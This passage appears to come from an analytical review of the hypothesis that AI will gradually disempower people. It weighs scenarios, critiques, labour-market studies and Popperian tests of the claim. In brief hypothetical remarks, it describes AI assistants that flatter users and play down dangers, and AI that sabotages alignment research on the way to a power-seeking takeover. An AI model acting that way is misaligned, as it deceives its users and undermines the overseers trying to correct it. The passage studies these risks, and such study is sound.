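One of the authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions fully breaking down. Ruthless marketing and manipulation do much of their harm without outright lies. AI systems could gain decision-making power in practice without legal rights, because they are faster and their work is hard to check. An executive who notices that the company is doing harm may also find that every competitor is doing the same, so closing one department would do little. These are reasons to doubt the three conditions, but they don't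 yet describe a sequence of events that leads to disempowerment.

Davidson came closest to stating a mechanism, while trying to make the best case for a view he doubted. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products for customers. The AI does not seek power, but it serves people imperfectly. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. People who object build fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Governments would like to agree on limits, but they would have to let each other inspect how they trained their AI, and they fear giving away secrets. In the end, people receive a tiny part of what the AI produces, and the rest goes to purposes that nobody values.

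Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He observed that cultures often change radically because older generations die, which would happen less if people lived very long lives. A co-author replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they leave work and become isolated, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone. Davidson also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He thought either developers would set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem and quickly reduce it, or the AI would sabotage that work, in which case the danger would be a takeover by power-seeking AI.

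A detailed story lets people disagree precisely, but more detail does not make it more likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance. Proponents can fairly answer that several stories may lead to the same end, so the total risk is higher than the chance of any one of them. They then have to describe the other stories, or at least say which steps all of them share. In the disempowerment argument, the shared step is that people lose their leverage when others no longer need their work.

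### Conflict, protest and other forces

Davidson and Greenblatt mostly ask what owners and their AI systems would do, while Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks how everyone else would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity*, from August 2026, he examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. He argues that both scenarios include feedback that makes the harm grow but none that would hold it back.

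Jedlička traces the gap to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In its weaker form, the view allows that society influences technology but still gives technology the leading part. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Three things are missing from the scenarios, on his account:

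- Conflict and protest. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them to organise.
- Differences between institutions. The European Union has a tradition of market regulation and workers' rights, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička thinks that a single worldwide slide is therefore unlikely.
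- Interpretation. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Workers may blame AI for job losses that came from bad management, and the blame can still start a movement.

People might react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they redirect its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. But he also expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose jobs and income depend on the industry, and some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them.

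The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss protest, and argue that AI policing and surveillance could make it much less effective. They also consider whether one institution could check another, and propose remedies that include taxes on AI income and rules requiring human oversight. Jedlička acknowledges the point about AI security forces but thinks they treat conflict only in passing. His criticism is strongest if their paper is a forecast. If it is a warning about what will happen unless people act, evidence that people are acting does not refute it.

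An opposing force can also be too weak to stop a trend. Suppose the share of a government's decisions made by AI is small and growing by 10 per cent a year. It would double in about seven years. If protests cut the growth to 6 per cent, doubling would take about 12 years. Only a stronger reaction would stop or reverse the growth. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' effects were mostly short-lived.

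Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest where an opposing force depends on the thing that AI removes. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it loses force as AI learns to do their jobs. Consumer boycotts weaken if people have less to spend. Protest depends less on work, since crowds can block streets whether or not they have jobs, but it may depend on soldiers who are unwilling to shoot. Votes and constitutional rights do not depend directly on work, so anyone who expects them to fail needs a separate reason, such as evidence that money from AI companies is deciding elections.

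The remaining claim is narrower than a smooth worldwide loss of human influence. People would have most of their leverage early, while employers and governments still needed them, and they would keep their influence only if they turned that leverage into laws and property that outlast it. Different countries could end up in very different positions. Rivalry might then push the more protective countries to relax their rules, or other countries might copy them. The paper's general argument about competition does not establish which effect would be stronger.

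Jedlička's own account is no easier to test. He allows that a backlash could stop AI development, fail, strengthen the existing order or lead to revolution, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for years before unrest broke out. He leaves the timing open and concedes that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. A long period without unrest would therefore not count against his account or that of Kulveit and colleagues. His individual mechanisms are more useful than the whole account because researchers could check whether displaced workers organise more when they are highly skilled, or whether countries with stronger labour protection adopt AI differently.

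### A form for stating a claim

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) already models each danger as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. In its chain for gradual loss of control, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. This chain is clear, but it covers only the version of the hypothesis in which people become poor. Greenblatt objects to that version because feeding everyone costs only about 1 per cent of the world's economic output, so even a small share of a much richer economy could keep people alive. People could be well fed and still have no influence, so a claim about influence needs its own chain.

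The six-part form below combines the arguments above. The example covers one link, from the loss of wages to the loss of political influence, in one kind of country.

| Part of the claim | The link between tax revenue and political influence |
|---|---|
| Driver | Companies replace paid workers with AI because it does the work more cheaply. |
| Channel | The government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI companies. |
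| Institution affected | The elected government of a country that now gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. |
| Harm | Laws and spending follow the wishes of most citizens less than before, and citizens cannot correct this through elections. |
| What keeps it going | AI companies use their importance as taxpayers to resist limits on replacing workers, which makes the government depend on them more. |
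| Countervailing forces | Elections, protest, constitutional rights, strikes by workers whom employers still need, and income or shares that citizens own directly. |

Someone can now dispute one row and accept the rest. An economist might accept the driver but expect displaced workers to find other jobs, in which case wages would remain the main source of tax. A political scientist might accept the change in revenue but doubt that it makes governments less responsive. Pensioners, for example, often pay little tax on work, yet politicians in democracies still compete for their votes.

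Evidence from rentier states bears on that second doubt but needs careful use. *Position* (2026) makes the same argument about tax revenue and proposes a tax on tokens, the small units in which AI systems process text. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil income to pay for public jobs and services. Their citizens do have little say in government, so the two countries fit a claim about lost influence better than one about poverty. But unlike the country in the table's example, neither had a strong elected government before the oil money came. Norway is closer to that example, and it remained a democracy after it found oil, but it is still an imperfect test because most Norwegians went on working and paying taxes.

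Writing out the channel also reveals a problem with the proposed remedy, a token tax. The tax would fund support for people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI for its revenue, which the claim says causes the harm. *Position* answers that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. An early law would help only if later governments could not easily redirect the money.

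Davidson suggested an arrangement that might do better. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum to invest, and the law would let people spend only the yearly return. Citizens would then have an income that did not depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute money. They would still need courts to protect their investments. A defender of the original claim would therefore have to explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would take their investments away, when it would also have to take those of the rich.

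## Separating structural harm from ordinary social change

Even a well-specified mechanism may describe ordinary social change. Electricity, cars and the internet all destroyed some jobs, altered habits and shifted power between groups, and a writer could have traced the causes of each change. Sceptics suspect that "structural risk" covers whichever of these changes the speaker dislikes. To answer them, someone who claims a structural risk has to show that AI adds something to changes already under way, and that the addition is harmful.

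### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that its effects will spread over decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also apply the word to technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

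Their reason is that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and people then have to change how they work. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained staff. Narayanan and Kapoor saw AI starting in a similar way. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

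Narayanan and Kapoor take large-scale social harms very seriously, including heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentration of power, erosion of trust, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than catastrophes such as an AI takeover, although the harms are unlikely to threaten human existence. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, whose harsh working conditions and exploitation provoked socialism. A technology can therefore be normal and still cause structural harm, so their case supports the sceptics only against claims that depend on AI being unlike anything before it.

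Narayanan and Kapoor also describe AI as amplifying society's existing instabilities. If they are right, we can only judge how much harm AI does by estimating how bad those instabilities would have become without it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology because it spreads slowly. It argues that slow adoption tells us about the institutions adopting AI, and that a slow transformation could still differ in kind from earlier ones. It acknowledges that many past predictions of upheaval were wrong, but argues that a rule drawn from those failures would exclude any change larger than the ones before it. It gives chess as an example. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat the computer Deep Blue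 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

Software engineering has already adopted AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, but some companies now write very little code by hand. The speed of adoption alone, however, does not determine whether a change is harmful.

### Whether people had the control to begin with

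A second version of the objection concerns gradual disempowerment, a term that implies people are losing control they now have. A commenter in an online discussion of the hypothesis doubted that they have it. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, legal protections and procedures would prevent them from reliably making that happen, and even a very large majority could not do it quickly. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold a great deal of power, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI. On this view the loss of collective control is not new, and AI is not obviously speeding it up.

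Another participant thought this understated what voters can do. If a large majority cared enough, the US Congress would have reason to pass a law, and laws can do a lot. People who lack power now mostly lack it relative to other people, which differs from humanity as a whole losing control.

One defender of the hypothesis accepted some continuity but thought the trend had begun earlier, with older technologies for processing information and modelling people that help turn money into influence. Algorithmic trading and marketing might be examples. Other defenders expect a break when people become redundant. Those who think AI continues an old trend have to show that the trend has become steeper, while those who expect a break have to show that people's influence depends on others needing their work, because the earlier trend would then be a poor guide.

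### Earlier alarms

New technologies often cause alarm, and some of it looks odd later. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children in a study of films and radio were severely addicted to crime dramas. Few parents today would worry about a child who listened to too much radio. Alarm can also hold a technology back. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a strong backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited its potential.

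Other alarms proved right. In the 1920s, doctors warned that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and American drivers used leaded petrol for decades before the government phased it out because lead was harming people, especially children. The doctors could point to a definite mechanism, and later researchers could measure lead in blood. Cars also took a long time to become safer because, in the early decades, people did not think safety was the manufacturers' responsibility.

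A list of false alarms is therefore a reason for caution, but it cannot decide the next case, and it is a weak guide to gradual disempowerment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, observe that in earlier waves of innovation the generality of human abilities kept people employed and real wages rising. Workers who lost one kind of job could do another that machines could not. People who predict that AI will remove this advantage expect the usual recovery to fail, so past recoveries do not refute them unless there is reason to think the advantage will last.

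### Five tests

Five questions help to separate structural harm from ordinary change. They are a synthesis that no single source sets out. A claim that fails the baseline test is not about AI. A claim that fails one of the other tests may still describe something serious, but it may be a case of bad engineering, one company's misconduct, a difference of taste, or a problem that society can correct in the usual way.

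**Would it happen without AI?** Lower hiring of junior programmers passes this test, at least at some large companies. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that adopting an AI coding assistant led companies to hire fewer junior programmers than they otherwise would have. The complaint that a majority of voters cannot make a company close a data centre fails the test, because voters could not reliably do so before AI either.

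**Does it persist when everyone acts lawfully and competently?** A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, fails this test. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It looked accurate when Epic checked it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Better engineering would have removed the error. Reduced junior hiring passes the test, because no law obliges a company to recruit beginners and each manager may be making a sensible decision. Graduates across the industry could still be unable to get the experience that employers later ask for.

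**Can any single actor stop it alone?** A harm passes this test if the answer is no. The danger from Cruise's self-driving cars fails, because Cruise could have deployed them more cautiously, as its rival Waymo did. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo's caution helped it commercially, and that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. The spread of algorithmic social media feeds passes. TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and a competitor that refused would have risked losing viewers without changing the other feeds. "Actor" has to mean one of the parties under pressure. If it included national governments, hardly any harm within one country would pass, because a legislature could bind all the companies at once.

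**Is it a harm by the standards of those affected?** So far, the reorganisation of office work in Denmark mostly fails this test. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, and those who used AI chatbots reported benefits that included time savings, better quality and greater job satisfaction. These workers do not describe the change as an injury, though a critic may regret it. Graduates who want a job and cannot find one do suffer harm by their own standards. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also counts American graduates who want work but have stopped looking or not yet started, which adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate for this group. Whether AI caused any of that unemployment is a separate question.

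Asking people whether a change has harmed them is a less reliable test when the technology may have shaped their standards. If an assistant flatters its users and plays down its own faults, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it hasn't harmed them. An investigator can then ask people who stopped using it, or give current users information they lacked and ask again. The results also depend on whom the investigator asks. A programmer who enjoys working with AI and a graduate whom the same company did not hire may give opposite answers, and an employee survey reaches only the programmer.

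**Does the change weaken people's means of correcting it?** The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 fails this test. Automated trading probably contributed to the crash, but the authorities could still investigate it and introduce new curbs, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. The Industrial Revolution also fails in an important respect. Its harms were enormous, but employers needed the workers they exploited, and those workers could strike and build political movements. AI surveillance that let a government identify the organisers of every protest would meet the test, because the people it harmed would lose one of the main ways to get it removed.

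A harm can be structural without passing this last test. For example, polluting factories may all face pressure to cut costs while voters can still regulate them. The test matters most for claims that a harm will become permanent.

### Working out the baseline

The baseline test requires arithmetic as well as judgement. Suppose entry-level jobs fall by 12 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 7 per cent in the others. Journalists would probably report the 12 per cent, but only the 5-point gap is a candidate for an effect of AI, because the 7 per cent fall happened where AI could do little.

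Now suppose the exposed occupations had already fallen behind the others by 2 points over an equally long period before the AI tools arrived. If this drift would have continued anyway, it accounts for 2 of the 5 points and leaves 3 to explain. Of every 1,000 entry-level jobs in the exposed occupations, 120 disappeared, and the baseline accounts for 90 of them.

Each step depends on an assumption that someone can dispute:

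- The earlier drift might not have continued at the same pace. If it had stopped, all 5 points would need explaining, and if it had doubled, only 1 would.
- AI may have affected the comparison group. People who could not find work in exposed occupations may have taken other jobs, which would keep employment there high and make the gap look larger than the net loss. If AI also destroyed jobs in the comparison group, the gap would be too small.
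- Something else may have started when AI did and hit the exposed occupations harder. A rise in interest rates would be a serious rival explanation if those occupations depended more on borrowed money.

AI might therefore explain the remaining 3 points, but attributing them to AI takes further evidence. Researchers can check whether the gap follows actual use of the technology, or compare employers that adopted it at different times for unrelated reasons.

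### The dispute over entry-level jobs

The same questions arise in research on AI and young workers. Most studies start from a measure of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. They focus on beginners because beginners often do standardised tasks and companies may stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

The most influential evidence of a decline comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Older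 workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and smaller or absent where people use it to support their own work.

The researchers also looked for an earlier trend. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning the exposed occupations to their 2018 and 2019 level by late 2022. The other 17 points took them below that level, so the end of the pandemic boom cannot explain the whole fall.

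Education weakens the result more than any other factor Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the fall in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 18 points to about 9. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Or the pandemic may have damaged students' education, in which case the larger figure overstates AI's effect. The payroll records also overrepresent large firms. A national census survey for 2022 to 2024 found a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

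Timing is the main evidence on the other side. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly American unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The change followed interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. Once the researchers allowed for this, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. In about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that the gaps opened before late 2022. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found in *Looking for the Ladder* that job advertisements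 fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT.

This evidence is strong against the claim that ChatGPT started the decline, but weaker against the claim that AI has since contributed to it. Unemployment insurance records cover people who have lost a job, so they miss graduates whom nobody hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the effect in reduced hiring. The interest-rate explanation also fits recent data poorly, because the gap in the payroll records kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the payroll estimate almost unchanged. But the researchers concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

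Unemployment surveys show little effect from AI. Fairlie and Wu studied American graduates aged 22 to 25 up to August 2026, reasoning that this was the first summer when AI was common enough in workplaces for an effect on new graduates to show. Their unemployment rate did not jump relative to previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching did not change this result. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed.

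These results are compatible with a real decline in some jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a shop manager is not unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses among young people, whose total employment fell by about 2 per cent. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, with a slight effect on total unemployment. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

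Studies of individual employers come closer to isolating AI's effect, because researchers can identify which employers adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey covering 7,000 workplaces to official records up to December 2024. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut hiring or employment more than the others. Among workers who used chatbots, they could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings and hours.

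Raymond and Dillon reached a different result with a different design. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, when it began selling the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to large firms in January 2023. Early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before the launch, so a plain comparison would have hidden any harm. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which companies had to review their GitHub contracts. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, and the companies had fixed these dates before Copilot existed, so the timing should be unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot and hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month than companies still awaiting one.

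Reviews led only a minority of the reviewed companies to adopt Copilot, so the effect on that minority must be larger than 7.6 per cent. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent, from about 55 people to 39 at a typical firm. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. Dismissals and resignations did not increase, and the total number of technical staff did not change within a year. Two checks support the design, because reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants after it.

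Raymond and Dillon also estimate that the baseline, in this case a wider economic contraction, explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Companies that never adopted Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent between January 2022 and December 2024.

The Danish and multinational studies may both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard examined general chatbots across many occupations, including teaching and law, whereas Raymond and Dillon examined a specialised tool for the work that language models did best. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a company selling a coding assistant has little to gain from a finding that the assistant reduces junior hiring. Raymond and Dillon's estimate covers only hiring by established companies, so it does not show whether the rejected applicants found technical jobs elsewhere.

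Both studies also predate the widespread use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combined records of AI use with 34.8 million American job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents, a typical difference between firms, had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine. The study predicts growth from exposure and lacks the kind of natural experiment that contract reviews provide, but it suggests that results from 2024 and 2025 may not describe 2026.

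The evidence is therefore strongest for a narrow claim, that AI coding tools reduced the hiring of junior software engineers at large companies that adopted them. AI has plausibly also reduced young people's employment in other exposed occupations, but the estimated size of that effect depends on how researchers account for education and interest rates, and on which data they use. Overall employment has not collapsed. In the payroll data, employment across all ages grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

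### From lost jobs to lost influence

Suppose the narrow claim is correct and the effect spreads until AI eliminates most entry-level office jobs. This would be a serious harm by the standards of the people affected. It would pass the baseline test and could happen without any company breaking the law, but it would not be the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

Their chain runs from lost work to lost wages, then to lower tax revenue from workers, and finally to governments that can neglect their citizens. The employment studies concern the beginning of this chain. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the employees in the payroll data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The Danish records show no fall in earnings. These changes would have had little effect on revenue from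 wage taxes.

The people who keep their jobs may even gain bargaining power. Raymond and Dillon found that companies that adopted AI raised their requirements for experienced software engineers, who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold an advanced degree. These hiring figures are consistent with two outcomes. If companies train fewer beginners, experienced engineers could become scarce and expensive later, but if AI also learns to do their work, their bargaining power would disappear.

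People who lose work can gain political influence. Unemployed graduates still vote, and they may have more time and more reason to organise. Employment records don't contain the evidence needed to show that they have lost influence. That would take evidence of how those in power respond, for instance that governments once changed policy when young people lost jobs and no longer do.

Workers' influence could also decline while employment stays the same. Some Danish workers now check what AI produces. One reviewer may correct the AI's mistakes and decide what the company does, while another approves everything because they have no time to read it. Both would appear in the records as employed at the same salary, so distinguishing uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them requires measuring something other than jobs and pay.

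## Saying in advance what would count against the claim

Someone who believes that AI is slowly taking influence away from people can find support in almost any employment figure. They can read job losses as a sign that workers are losing leverage, and steady employment as a sign that people may only be approving what the AI decides. Either reading could be right, but a believer who chooses one after seeing the figures has learned nothing from them. To avoid this, the believer can say beforehand which results would count against the claim. This demand comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and critics of AI warnings still use his vocabulary.

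### What Popper asked of a theory

*Science*, Popper's (1957) lecture on his early work, describes Vienna in 1919, when he and his fellow students were discussing Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history and the psychology of Freud and Adler. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmation of these thinkers' theories everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said his confidence came from his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler had presumably now added this case to that experience.

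Popper also imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Freud's followers could explain both men just as easily. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, which hardly anyone would otherwise have expected. Photographs taken during an eclipse could have contradicted this by showing the stars in their usual positions.

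Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would not have made without the theory. He considered a theory scientific if some conceivable observation would refute it, and he thought a theory was better the more it ruled out.

Popper did not think untestable theories must be false. He wanted to separate science from pseudoscience, and he knew that pseudoscience is sometimes right. He did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important. So a critic who shows that a claim of structural risk is untestable has shown only that its supporters cannot yet cite evidence for it.

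Marxism is the closer parallel for structural risk. Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. An immunising move is a rescue of this kind, which Popper called a "conventionalist stratagem".

Gradual disempowerment could have the same problem, because the hypothesis has one version in which people without work become poor and another in which people stay prosperous. Someone making the claim can avoid the problem by choosing a version before looking at the evidence. Rising incomes among people without work would refute the first version but not the second. The second would fail if governments kept answering to their citizens for generations after no longer needing their citizens' work.

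### Trends and the conditions behind them

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as articles in 1944 and 1945, attacks the belief that history follows laws or trends towards an inevitable outcome. *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, an article on the website Farnam Street, reproduces the main passages. People can test a law because it applies to many cases. For example, any thread that can carry only one pound will break if someone hangs two pounds on it. But human history happens only once, and Popper compared it to a single caterpillar. Someone who had watched only that caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly.

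History contains trends, but they last only as long as the conditions that produce them. Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper replied that nobody should expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He wanted anyone who relied on a trend to keep imagining conditions under which it would disappear. Historicists could not do this, a failure he called "a poverty of imagination". Jedlička makes a modern version of the same point in complaining that disempowerment scenarios leave out protest and institutional differences.

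Popper later added a logical argument that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. New knowledge strongly affects that course, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. He still accepted predictions about what would happen under stated conditions.

These arguments are a serious problem for anyone who says that people will lose control to AI whatever they do. They are less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose claim depends on AI becoming a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, and who propose ways to avoid losing control. But that condition is itself a prediction about future inventions. Someone making the claim carefully would estimate the condition's probability separately and concentrate on what should follow if it holds.

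Stating the condition also makes it possible to judge a warning that people have acted on. Programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong, either because the repairs worked or because the danger had been small from the start. Sceptics later pointed out that Italy had prepared much less than the United States and also had few failures, which is better evidence because it compares places that responded differently. Likewise, if some countries pass laws to protect people's influence from AI and similar countries do not, someone who believes the warning should expect people to lose more influence in the countries without the laws, and should become less confident if that doesn't happen.

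In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If so, conditional claims will not end these debates, but they may show which parts are about facts.

### Acceptable and unacceptable rescues

Popper's standard needs two corrections, and one is that nobody can test a theory on its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists derive each prediction from a theory together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

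Astronomers faced this problem when Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

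Both proposals protected Newton's laws from an observation that seemed to contradict them, and they were legitimate because they gave astronomers a place to look and could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a believer in structural risk predicts that AI companies will use their influence to prevent a strict AI law, and the law passes anyway. The believer replies that the companies wrote it. Anyone can test this reply by comparing the law with what the companies asked for and checking whether they lobbied against it. If the record shows that they fought the law and lost, the prediction has failed. A believer who then says that the companies were only pretending to fight is making an immunising move, unless there is some way to check.

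The other correction concerns probability. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, so even that result does not strictly refute the claim that the coin is fair. Popper accepted this and suggested that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. Claims of structural risk are mostly about likelihood, and the evidence is rarely that lopsided, so it is more useful to ask how much a given result should change someone's confidence.

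### What an observation does to a 20 per cent credence

Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely to be true. The claimant names an observation in advance. It has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false.

Of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 would be true and 800 false. The observation would occur for 180 of the true claims and 240 of the false ones, or 420 in total. If the analyst sees it, the credence should rise to 180 out of 420, or about 43 per cent. The observation would not occur for the other 20 true claims and 560 false ones, so if the analyst does not see it, the credence should fall to 20 out of 580, or about 3 per cent.

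The effect depends on how different the two chances are:

| Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Credence if the observation occurs | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

If the observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the credence stays at 20 per cent whatever happens. A believer who can explain any outcome is in this position.

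An observation can also provide almost no evidence for a claim because something else would have produced it. If rising interest rates would probably have reduced junior hiring anyway, a fall in junior hiring has perhaps an 80 per cent chance of occurring even if AI had no effect, so seeing it barely changes the credence that AI had one. Work on baselines lets an analyst estimate how likely an observation would be if the claim were false.

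An analyst cannot consistently gain confidence in a claim from every possible result. In the original example, the analyst has a 42 per cent chance of ending up at 43 per cent and a 58 per cent chance of ending up at about 3 per cent, which averages out to the initial 20 per cent. Someone who would become more worried whether a strict law passed or failed has made a mistake.

Excuses made afterwards don't restore the lost confidence either. The 90 per cent figure already allows a 10 per cent chance that the observation fails to appear even if the claim is true, perhaps because of a recession or an unexpected court ruling. That 10 per cent covers the court ruling, so a believer who cites it afterwards must still lower the credence to about 3 per cent.

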